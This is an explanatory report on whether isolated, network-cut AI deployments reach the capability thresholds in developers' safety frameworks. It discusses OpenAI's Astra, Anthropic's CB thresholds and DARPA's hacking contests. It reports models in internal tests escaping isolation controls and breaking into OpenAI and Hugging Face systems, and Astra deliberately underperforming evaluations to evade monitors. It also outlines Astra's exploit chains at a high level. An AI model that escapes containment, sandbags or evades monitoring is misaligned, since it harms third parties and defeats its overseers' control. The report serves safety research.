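# Whether any isolated AI deployment crosses dangerous-capability thresholds

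## What isolation and a dangerous-capability threshold mean

An isolated AI deployment is an AI system that runs with no route to the public internet, whether or not people use it. Government agencies run language models on classified networks, biologists run protein-design models on their own machines, and contest organisers have run bug-hunting programs on closed test ranges. AI developers have recently begun isolating their systems too. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes how the company now trains its most advanced models offline.

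In the same years, the leading developers began to publish safety frameworks. These define levels of dangerous ability, known as capability thresholds, and commit the developers to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. This report examines the claim that nobody has isolated a system that reaches a threshold, and that the only systems isolated so far are too weak to need it.

The answer matters because people may use past deployments to judge how well isolation works. Many AI systems have run in isolation without incident. But if none of them had any skill at breaking into computers, their isolation was barely tested, and that record is little evidence about whether isolation would contain a dangerous system.

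*On Controllability of AI* (2020), a sceptical survey, concludes that boxing a powerful AI is unlikely to work, and cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues. The proof assumes a procedure that can tell, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people. Applied to a program that carries out an arbitrary computation and then does harm, this procedure would reveal whether the computation ever finishes, which no general procedure can decide. The survey notes that the result holds for arbitrary programs. It therefore rules out a universal checker but doesn't settle whether a particular network will hold a particular model.

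*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) argues for gaining experience early, on systems that are not yet worrying, so that engineers can fit containment tools into their ordinary work and check them without having to get them right the first time. This is a fair argument for practising on weak systems, but such practice mostly shows that the tools run, and shows much less about whether they can keep a system contained. A case from 2026 suggests that tools can run and still fail badly at containment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

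### Networks, people and resources

A developer can cut a system off from outside networks, from people, or from resources such as money, computing power and rented services. In practice, a system can be cut off from one of these and still have access to the others.

The strictest form of network isolation is the air gap. USC's *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms from CISA* (2020), a copy of definitions from the US cybersecurity agency, defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical connection, so data crosses only by controlled transfer. Much isolation is less strict. A computing cluster behind a firewall that blocks the internet is isolated, but it is still physically connected, and a configuration mistake can restore access.

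OpenAI's offline training shows that an AI system can be cut off from the internet and still have ample computing power. According to the company's statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reprints, OpenAI replaced the live internet with a cached copy of the web and set aside substantial computing power for AI agents that attack the boundary from inside.

A model that only its developer's staff can use is not isolated in the sense used here if it has network access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety policy of November 2026, describes how employees can give internally deployed models access to the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

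ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that browsed the live web on a user's behalf, had restrictions on its resources but not on its network access or users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report released with it, the company trained the agent to refuse tasks such as transfers between financial accounts. In tests of high-stakes financial tasks, it refused correctly 89% of the time. This training partly restricted the agent's access to money, but trained behaviour is a weaker barrier than a physical disconnection.

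In this report, a system is sealed if it is isolated and also cut off from ordinary users and from outside money, computing power and services. Sealed systems are much rarer than isolated ones.

### Why operators isolate a system

A hospital that runs a language model on a disconnected server does so to protect its patients' records, and it would disconnect a spreadsheet for the same reason. The model's capability has little to do with the decision. Models on classified networks are isolated for much the same reason, to keep the user's data secret.

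Some AI systems run offline because it is cheaper or more convenient, not because anyone decided to isolate them. The model may fit on a workstation, a factory may have a poor internet connection, or a cloud subscription may cost more than using a machine the laboratory already owns.

Contest organisers have a different worry: a competitor with a connection could get outside help. Evaluators face a similar problem, which they call contamination. OpenAI points out in the ChatGPT agent report that a model that can browse may find a test's answers online and score well without having the ability being tested. Cutting the network makes the contest fair and the score meaningful, whether the entrant is weak or strong.

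Theft is a harder case. A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and whoever copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a defence that limits how fast data can leave the computers holding the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the transfer would show up as unusual traffic. Anthropic introduced this control as part of a stricter security standard, which its policy tied to a capability threshold. But the control is meant to stop an outsider from taking the model and using it elsewhere. A cap on large outbound flows would not necessarily stop the model itself from sending a few kilobytes of attack code.

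In containment, the operator isolates the system because it might act on the outside world in ways nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives this reason, explaining that during training the company cannot yet rely on alignment (a model's reliable pursuit of what its developers intend) to prevent harm. It therefore uses restricted environments and monitoring, and at each stage judges whether these protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI adds that the Hugging Face break-in showed the danger of relying on restricted environments alone.

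These reasons differ in whether they would still apply to a much weaker model. The hospital would still disconnect its server, the contest organiser would still pull the cable, and the laboratory would still save on its cloud bill. An operator worried about theft would relax somewhat, because a stolen model would be worth less. An operator worried about containment would have no reason to isolate a model that could do nothing harmful outside. Containment is therefore the only one of the five that makes isolation a response to what the system itself could do.

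Operators can have more than one motive for isolating a model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced new security measures for its more capable models while developing Astra, its 2026 flagship. These included isolated test environments and restricted network access, which can help contain a model, and encryption of the weights, which protects against theft. OpenAI also paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new rules. Outsiders can't tell why a model is isolated from the isolation alone, so evidence of motive has to come mostly from what operators write.

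### What a safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a company's published protocol for keeping the risks of its most advanced models at a level it considers acceptable. The first was published in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

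Some of this is now required by law. METR notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

Companies' frameworks have a similar structure. The developer describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, identifies the capability the model would need, tests for it, and ties the result to safeguards. These include security for the weights, limits on use, and, in most frameworks, conditions for halting deployment or development. OpenAI has two levels, High and, above it, Critical. A model at High needs full safeguards before release and appropriate security during development, while one at Critical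 also needs safeguards against the associated harm during development, regardless of release plans. This difference matters for isolated systems because many are never released to the public.

Comparing a test result with a threshold takes judgement because most thresholds are written descriptions rather than scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, lists two alternative conditions for Critical in cybersecurity, one of which is that a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. No single test measures that, so evaluators set tasks that stand in for it and try to draw out the model's best performance, for instance by using a version trained not to refuse or by giving it better prompts and tools. In its report on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI calls the results a lower bound because another method might draw out more capability.

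People then decide whether the evidence shows the ability that the threshold describes. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges a model's risk from reports on its capabilities and safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a critical review, faults the company for not giving the criteria the group will use. Some developers try to be more exact, and METR singles out xAI and Magic for emphasizing numerical benchmarks.

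*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says that company thresholds often leave unclear whether they apply to the model's raw ability or to the model together with its user and surroundings. Disconnecting a model from the network changes its surroundings but not the model itself. If a threshold applies to the model in its setting, isolation could bring a system below it. If it applies to the model alone, isolation is a safeguard but doesn't change whether the model crosses the threshold. OpenAI's description of Astra supports the model-alone reading, at least for that company. OpenAI writes that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". A copy of Astra on a disconnected machine has lost the access, but the description still fits the model. This report uses the model-alone reading throughout, because otherwise a perfectly isolated system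 could almost never count as dangerous, and the definition would settle the report's question.

### Four possible standings

A system can stand in one of four relations to a given threshold:

- Declared above: the developer has stated that the model reaches the threshold. OpenAI did this on 1 September 2026, when it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.
- Treated as above: the developer applies the threshold's safeguards as a precaution, because it cannot rule out that the model reaches it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on these terms in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice do severe biological harm. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4, whose better test results, as Anthropic explained, meant it could no longer exclude the need for stricter protection.
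- Below: the developer has tested the model and concluded that it falls short. Anthropic reached this conclusion about Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4.
- Not assessed: nobody has published a comparison. This is the usual position of systems whose makers have no framework. It can also arise where methods are thin; METR quotes the framework of G42, an Emirati company, on the shortage of research into evaluating biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on biological data.

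"Not assessed" does not mean "below", even for a system that is probably weak. Under the policy Anthropic applied in 2025, the stricter safeguards took effect if a model reached a threshold, and also if the company had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below it, so classifying a model as "below" required evidence.

A threshold classification also applies to one model, one kind of danger and one date. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, High but not Critical in cybersecurity. The same August 2026 post included Astra among the models treated as above the Critical threshold, and less than a month later, after more tests, OpenAI declared that Astra was above it. The thresholds can also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising the framework itself, so a classification under one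 version may not carry over to the next.

### The test, tried on a laptop

The following sections establish, for each kind of isolated system, what it is cut off from, why its operator cut it off, which threshold would apply, and how the system compares with that threshold. An isolated system that its developer has declared above a threshold, or treats as above one, is a counterexample to the claim that only weak systems get isolated. It is a stronger counterexample if the operator isolated the system to contain it.

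Someone who downloads a small language model to a laptop, switches off the wireless connection, and uses the model to tidy up some notes on a train journey has isolated it but not sealed it. The model has no network access, no money, and only one processor, but its user can copy out anything it writes. The owner is running it this way for convenience, and perhaps for privacy, without having thought about containment.

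The relevant threshold is probably the one for help with biological weapons. A disconnected model can't attack a distant server, but it can still give a user dangerous advice to act on elsewhere. Disconnecting a model removes almost none of the risk that comes from what users learn from it, and this will also matter for far more capable systems.

The laptop model's classification depends on who trained it. If the developer has no framework and has published no tests, the entry is "not assessed". Changing that to "below" need not be expensive. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft template for developers whose models are not at the forefront, starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations and applies a general capability threshold before the thresholds for particular hazards. A small model that did badly on the general tests would not normally need the expensive tests for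 particular hazards.

So the laptop fits the claim. Its system is very likely weak, and it is isolated for reasons unrelated to any danger. The laptop is not evidence that isolation works, because nothing on it was capable of testing the isolation.

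## The thresholds developers have set and which models have crossed them

A capability threshold describes whose ability a model raises, what that person can then do, and how much of the work still needs a human. Developers define these differently, so a GPT model above OpenAI's threshold and a Claude model above Anthropic's may not have shown the same capability. The exact wording of each threshold therefore matters when comparing an isolated system with either model.

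### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High threshold could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a model at Critical could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

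In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject, which suggests a biology student more than a member of the general public. The model doesn't have to invent anything, and the novice can still do all of the laboratory work.

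OpenAI measures this help against what the novice could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. That baseline makes the threshold easier to reach, because all the help chatbots have added since 2021 counts, even if a competitor's chatbot would help just as much.

A model reaches Critical in biology and chemistry if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the top class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. In this second case, the threat can be a known, regulated agent instead of a new one.

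OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could do more damage than chemical ones, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A rating of "High in biology and chemistry" is therefore based mostly on tests of biology.

A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that currently limit the scale of cyber operations. It could do this by automating an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The cybersecurity thresholds don't mention novices, so a model could qualify by helping someone already skilled attack far more targets.

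A model reaches Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and write working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. It must be able to do this for flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also reaches Critical if it can carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal, which also leaves very little for a human to do. Whether a model meets a threshold depends heavily on words like "meaningful", "reasonably" and "many", which two careful evaluators could read differently.

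OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, gives a second set of definitions, written to satisfy Californian and European law. It divides cyber and weapons capabilities into three tiers each, and Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. The two documents differ mainly in the harm they are meant to prevent. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths. The capability descriptions are almost the same, so a model should normally fall at the equivalent level under both.

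These definitions may change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a revision of its Preparedness Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The revision is meant to bring the company's safeguards together across training and deployment. OpenAI still used the cybersecurity conditions from April 2025 when it assessed Astra in September. By mid-November, it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use, and required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. These additions concern the requirements a model must meet before it moves on, not the definitions of High and Critical.

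### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, usually called CB-1 and CB-2. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out their current wording.

CB-1 covers weapons that already exist. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

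CB-2 covers new weapons and much better equipped groups. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. Such a team would normally need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if it can take that specialist's place, so that the team can complete every step from designing an agent to spreading it. The weapon must be capable of consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

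This wording dates from May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to Anthropic's documents, describes the earlier version as focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the change a clarification, and the new wording may well be what the company had always meant. The two wordings could still classify some models differently, because a model can assist a team of experts long before it can replace the specialist they lack. The July revision changed the threshold for automated AI research and several reporting rules but not the weapons thresholds.

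The older AI Safety Levels (ASLs) cause a lot of confusion because their meaning has changed. In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, an ASL could describe either a model or a set of safeguards. Since October 2024 it has described only safeguards, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) presents the ASL standards as technical and operational measures. Strictly speaking, an "ASL-3 model" is a model running under ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic may have applied before establishing that the model needed them.

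The 2025 policy also had two weapons thresholds. The lower one, like CB-1, was tied to ASL-3. The higher one, which Anthropic (2026) dates to March 2025, concerned models that could substantially help moderately resourced states with their weapons programmes. CB-1 and CB-2 are the nearest successors to these thresholds, but the match is loose, particularly for CB-2.

In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic stopped setting out numbered levels for future models because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It plans to keep ASL-3 or better protections for models at CB-1, and to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses for models at CB-2. A Claude model could therefore cross CB-2 without Anthropic announcing ASL-4.

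Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for weapons and others for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research, but none for cybersecurity. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing a TechCrunch report on a company filing, reports that Anthropic is considering another update, to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. That would not in itself affect the weapons thresholds.

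### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. The cyber level applies the same test to help with high-impact attacks. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach before the critical level.

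Expected harm depends on what the model can do, how many people would attempt an attack, how far they would get without help, and how well their targets are defended. Two evaluators could therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it crosses Google DeepMind's level.

Meta also uses the words "High" and "Critical", but with different meanings from OpenAI's. The 2025 version of its Frontier AI Framework defines both levels by threat scenarios, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, or the spread of known biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. A model is Critical if it would uniquely enable one of these scenarios and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment setting. A model is High if it gives significant uplift but doesn't enable a whole scenario, and Meta plans to hold such a model back until mitigations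 bring the risk down to moderate.

Meta's definition includes the deployment setting, so it fits poorly with the reading that thresholds apply to the model alone. If Meta ran a model on a disconnected network, that might take it out of Critical for cyberattacks, even though its capabilities would not change. Under OpenAI's definitions, disconnecting the model would not change its rating.

### One model, several verdicts

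A model that can coach a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, but cannot help spread it, would be High under OpenAI's definition, which requires only that the novice can create the threat. It would not meet CB-1, which also requires help with deployment.

Among the upper thresholds, a model could also reach OpenAI's Critical without reaching CB-2. A model that runs laboratory equipment and makes a known, regulated pathogen entirely by itself would be Critical but would not reach CB-2, which is about new weapons. A model that helps an experienced virologist design a new pathogen might also be Critical, but it would be below CB-2 if it couldn't do the virologist's job for a team that lacked one. CB-2 looks harder to reach than Critical, mainly because the model has to supply the rare expertise and support every stage up to the release of the weapon.

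The difference is greatest in cybersecurity, where Anthropic has nothing for a model to cross. Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released in September 2026, shows how much ability can go unclassified as a result. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports its results on CyScenarioBench, a test of whether a model can plan and carry out cyber operations with several stages. Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each of ten challenges, under three sets of safeguards:

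| Safeguards | Trials blocked at some point | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Access for verified defenders | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Access for authorised attack testing | 0 of 50 | 34 |

All three rows use the same model, so the increase from 0 to 34 comes from the difference in safeguards. If a capability threshold applies to the model alone, the bottom row is the relevant one. Completing 68% of the trials might be enough for High under OpenAI's definition, if the simulated targets were reasonably well defended. But Anthropic has no threshold that would require it to make that judgement, and a benchmark score alone isn't enough to make it. In this report's terms, Opus 5.5 is therefore "not assessed" in cybersecurity, although Anthropic has clearly tested it.

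Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but it has restricted a model for something close to containment reasons. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company postponed the release of its newest model in November and limited employees' use of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that without matching safeguards the model was more likely to be misused or to take unauthorised actions, such as hacking. Anyone who looked only at threshold announcements would miss this restriction.

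### Where the models stand

The table gives the main published standings in date order and marks the precautionary ones.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's lower weapons threshold (2025 policy) | Treated as above (precautionary) |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Treated as above (precautionary) |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google DeepMind's weapons level | Alert threshold reached (precautionary) |
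| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Treated as above (precautionary) |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic CB-1 | "Likely crossed" |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Treated as above (precautionary) |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Declared above |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic CB-1 | Declared above |
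| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic CB-2 | Below |

Meta has no row because its framework is meant to reduce a model's risk to moderate before release. Any model it releases should therefore count as moderate risk under those rules, but that classification is little evidence of what the model could do without its safeguards.

Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, doesn't fit clearly under either heading. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's assessment, records that the model had "likely crossed" CB-1. The notes mention specific, actionable information that saves even experts substantial time. This is evidence of real ability, but CB-1 requires a model to enable a science graduate to make and use a weapon, which is not the same as saving an expert time.

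The way developers test models helps explain why all four entries from 2025 and early 2026 are precautionary. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but that a high score on them doesn't establish that it has. As models improve, their scores become too high for the developer to rule the threshold out, and for a while there may be nothing that shows they have crossed it.

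That gap lasted less than a month for Astra. OpenAI based the precautionary rating on a few days of internal test results and on expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company released Astra two days after declaring it Critical, but restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

A "below" verdict also warrants some suspicion, because it assumes the model tried. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, a behavior developers call sandbagging. OpenAI found this largely by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and Astra otherwise violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, so the finding isn't evidence that any published score is false. But a low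 score from a very capable model is weaker evidence that it lacks a capability than the same score from a simple one.

### The evidence for rating Astra Critical

OpenAI supports Astra's rating with automated benchmarks and assessments led by human experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. This is the most impressive of the benchmark scores but probably the least informative, because the vulnerabilities were already public and Astra's training data might have included some of them, or even their solutions.

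OpenAI shared this worry and built a replacement from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. All 20 became public more recently, between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra achieved arbitrary code execution (making the target run any code the attacker chooses) much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and with far less output. Astra also discovered two zero-day vulnerabilities and used them as part of an attack. Doing so goes beyond what the benchmark was built to measure and is much closer to the ability in the definition of Critical.

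The experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that began when someone opened a web page file. The attack escaped the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the machine, and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws so that an ordinary user account could gain complete control.

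This is strong evidence that Astra can attack well-defended software, but it doesn't fully match the threshold's definition, which refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI describes detailed results for one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. Extending these results to other systems is an inference, but it seems reasonable because these are among the hardest targets in ordinary computing, and a model that can break them can probably break a lot of less carefully written software.

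The formal definition also requires the model to work "without human intervention". In its announcement, OpenAI described Astra as working without a person guiding each step, which still allows for someone to choose the target, set up the tools and step in occasionally. The expert-led assessments may have involved that kind of help, so a strict reader could argue that OpenAI has shown slightly less than its definition requires.

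I would not make too much of this.

If the rating is wrong, OpenAI has been too cautious, and the mistake has significantly delayed its work and restricted access. Astra is the clearest available test of the claim that only weak systems get isolated, because OpenAI has declared it above the highest cyber threshold in the company's framework.

### The evidence on novices and biological weapons

The evidence for the biological ratings is much less direct because developers cannot ask students to make a dangerous pathogen and count how many succeed. Evaluators rely instead on written questions, expert opinion and harmless substitute tasks.

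A randomised laboratory trial has come closer to measuring the ability that High describes. It compared 153 novices, some with help from mid-2025 language models (the same generation as ChatGPT agent) and some without. The trial found no significant uplift, as 5.2% of the novices with the models completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

These percentages represent very few people. If the groups were about the same size, roughly four novices completed the sequence with a model and five without one. A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from the models lowering the success rate by about nine percentage points to raising it by six. At the upper end of that range, the models would nearly have doubled the novices' success rate. So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as half of the novices succeeding,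 but it can't rule out a moderate one.

The result is still a reason not to read too much into a precautionary rating. Even with help from a model that can answer difficult questions about laboratory methods, a beginner may be unable to carry them out, perhaps because they don't notice a mistake or lack the manual skill. If this is common, ratings based on written tests will tend to come too early. On the trial's evidence, the High rating for ChatGPT agent may well have been premature as a measure of how much the model could help a typical novice.

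OpenAI's decision was still a reasonable precaution. The company had to decide in July 2025 with the evidence it had, and wrongly ruling out help with a biological weapon could lead to enormous harm. The trial also can't show whether later models, such as Mythos Preview or Opus 5.5, cross the threshold, because they may give better advice than anything the novices used.

A precautionary biological rating is therefore weaker evidence of dangerous ability than OpenAI's declaration about Astra. If an operator isolates a model that is treated as above a biological threshold only as a precaution, this is evidence against the claim that all isolated systems are too weak to need isolation. It does not show whether the model could have given a novice the help that the threshold describes.

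## Vulnerability-finding systems in sealed competitions and test ranges

Programs that hunt for software flaws have run on closed networks since at least 2016. They are a better test of the claim than a note-taking model on a laptop, because finding flaws is part of OpenAI's cyber thresholds. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held two contests for such programs, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now measures general-purpose language models on simulated networks.

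Hacking involves several skills, and a system can have one without the others. Finding a flaw means producing an input that makes a program misbehave, usually by crashing. Patching it means changing the code so that the input does no harm and the program still works. Exploiting it means using the flaw to take control of the program or read its secrets, which is usually much harder than causing a crash. Running a whole attack also requires surveying an unfamiliar network, getting in, and moving from one machine to the next. Finding and patching flaws is enough to help a defender a lot, but the cyber thresholds cover exploits and whole attacks.

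### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. More than 100 teams had entered, and seven reached the final, each with a machine that had to play without human help. The top three won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. DARPA's page on the contest, *CGC*, describes the contest network as purpose-built and air-gapped.

The seven air-gapped supercomputers stood on a stage in front of an audience, and Computerworld reported that only power cables and cooling water connected them to the outside world. A robot moved discs with a record of the machines' activity to separate computers so that officials could follow the game. The supercomputers also had no users during play, so they were sealed in this report's terms.

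The contest's air gap was there to prevent tampering, according to Communications of the ACM. Brumley, who led the winning team, likewise wrote in the computing magazine ;login: (2018) that it kept out any attempt at help or interference. *House Rules* (2018), in IEEE Security & Privacy, lists discouraging collusion and cheating among the aims of the scoring. These stated aims all concern interference by people, not the possibility of a machine reaching systems outside the contest.

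The contest software ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA designed for the contest. A program on DECREE could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, compared with hundreds on an ordinary one. Programs had no files to work with and did not share memory. This removed most of the complications of real computing, so the competing machines could mainly analyze the logic of each program. The programs were also new, so an exploit for one of them had no target outside the contest.

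The game had 96 rounds. The start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, indicate that each round took less than six minutes, including breaks. The organisers gave every machine the same compiled programs, which contained hidden flaws. A machine could respond with a repaired version, a firewall rule, or a proof that it could exploit a program. LegitBS (2016), which ran a tournament for human teams in the same format, explains that competitors uploaded their exploits to the scoring system rather than launching them themselves.

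In the qualifying round, a machine could prove a vulnerability by crashing the program, but the final required one of two stronger proofs. The machine could show control over the program by crashing it at a chosen address with a chosen value in one of the processor's registers, or it could read four consecutive bytes from a secret page of memory. LegitBS's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, a guide for people writing the programs, suggests treating this page as a store of passwords or other secrets. Both kinds of proof are small exploits, so the machines exploited vulnerabilities as well as finding and patching them.

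Scores also depended on keeping the programs running properly. Computerworld describes a machine named Rubeus that apparently removed one of its own patches because the patch reduced availability, which was hurting its score more than the flaw was likely to.

The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure. It did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds, almost a third of the game, because data was taking too long to reach it. This led fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, to ask whether the best strategy had been not to play. Mayhem kept its lead while inactive, so it may not have won by attacking well, and the final ranking is weak evidence of offensive ability.

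Within days, Mayhem faced human opponents, which gave a better comparison. DARPA (2016) announced that it was the first machine invited to the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, the hacker conference held alongside the final. Mayhem, the best automated bug hunter of 2016, finished last there against some of the world's strongest human teams, even though the format was designed for machines.

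### The AI Cyber Challenge of 2025

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose scored final opened in June 2025, used real open-source software instead of invented programs. The organisers planted flaws in copies of projects such as curl, which transfers data between computers, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. Seven teams' systems then worked through the copies for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA cared most about repair, and its scoring rules gave a patch three times the weight of a found flaw.

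*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of all seven systems and describes how they worked. For each task, a system received a project's source code, the tools to build it, and one or more harnesses, which are small programs that feed data into a chosen part of the project. In some tasks the system had to search all of the code, and in others it also received a recent code change and had to find the flaw that the change introduced or exposed.

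All seven systems used fuzzing, a technique that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Most also used language models to read the code, pick out suspicious places, and try to write an input that would trigger a flaw there. When a language model's input failed, the system could give it to the fuzzer as a starting point, and a few small changes might make it crash the program.

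DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as something that lets a competitor crash the program through a harness. To prove one, a competitor must supply an input that reliably causes the crash, but does not have to take control of any system.

Next, a language model worked out the cause of the crash and wrote a patch. The system then rebuilt the project, replayed the crashing input, and usually ran the project's own tests. If something failed, the model got the error and tried again. These checks catch many bad patches but not all. When Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler patching programs, human reviewers rejected 38% and 46% of the patches that had passed every automatic check. Some of those patches hid the crash without fixing its cause.

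The headline results come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which the agency corrected after first publishing too high a total for the planted flaws (70 instead of 63):

| Result | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Share of planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
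| Patches for real flaws | – | 11 |

The systems patched 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 they found, though DARPA in one place describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. Zhang and colleagues, working from the contest database, report higher numbers for the real flaws, with 25 found and 12 patched.

No single system matched these totals, which combine the results of seven. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *ATLANTIS* that their winning system found 43 flaws. Many of the flaws were also fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, could detect 34 of the 63. The seven systems found another 22 that fuzzing missed, which is good evidence that the language models helped. In 15 of those cases, however, the system had been told which code had changed, a hint that an attacker facing a large program usually doesn't have.

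DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking several of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, so a $152 average implies almost 2,400 successes. But Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions across all seven teams after leaving out duplicates, and some of those were wrong. DARPA's average therefore seems to include duplicates. One system, which broke down early, sent in more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Without duplicates, the cost was over $600 per success. Dividing the total by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 each, though that includes the cost of seven teams working on the same problems.

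### Commercial models behind the firewall

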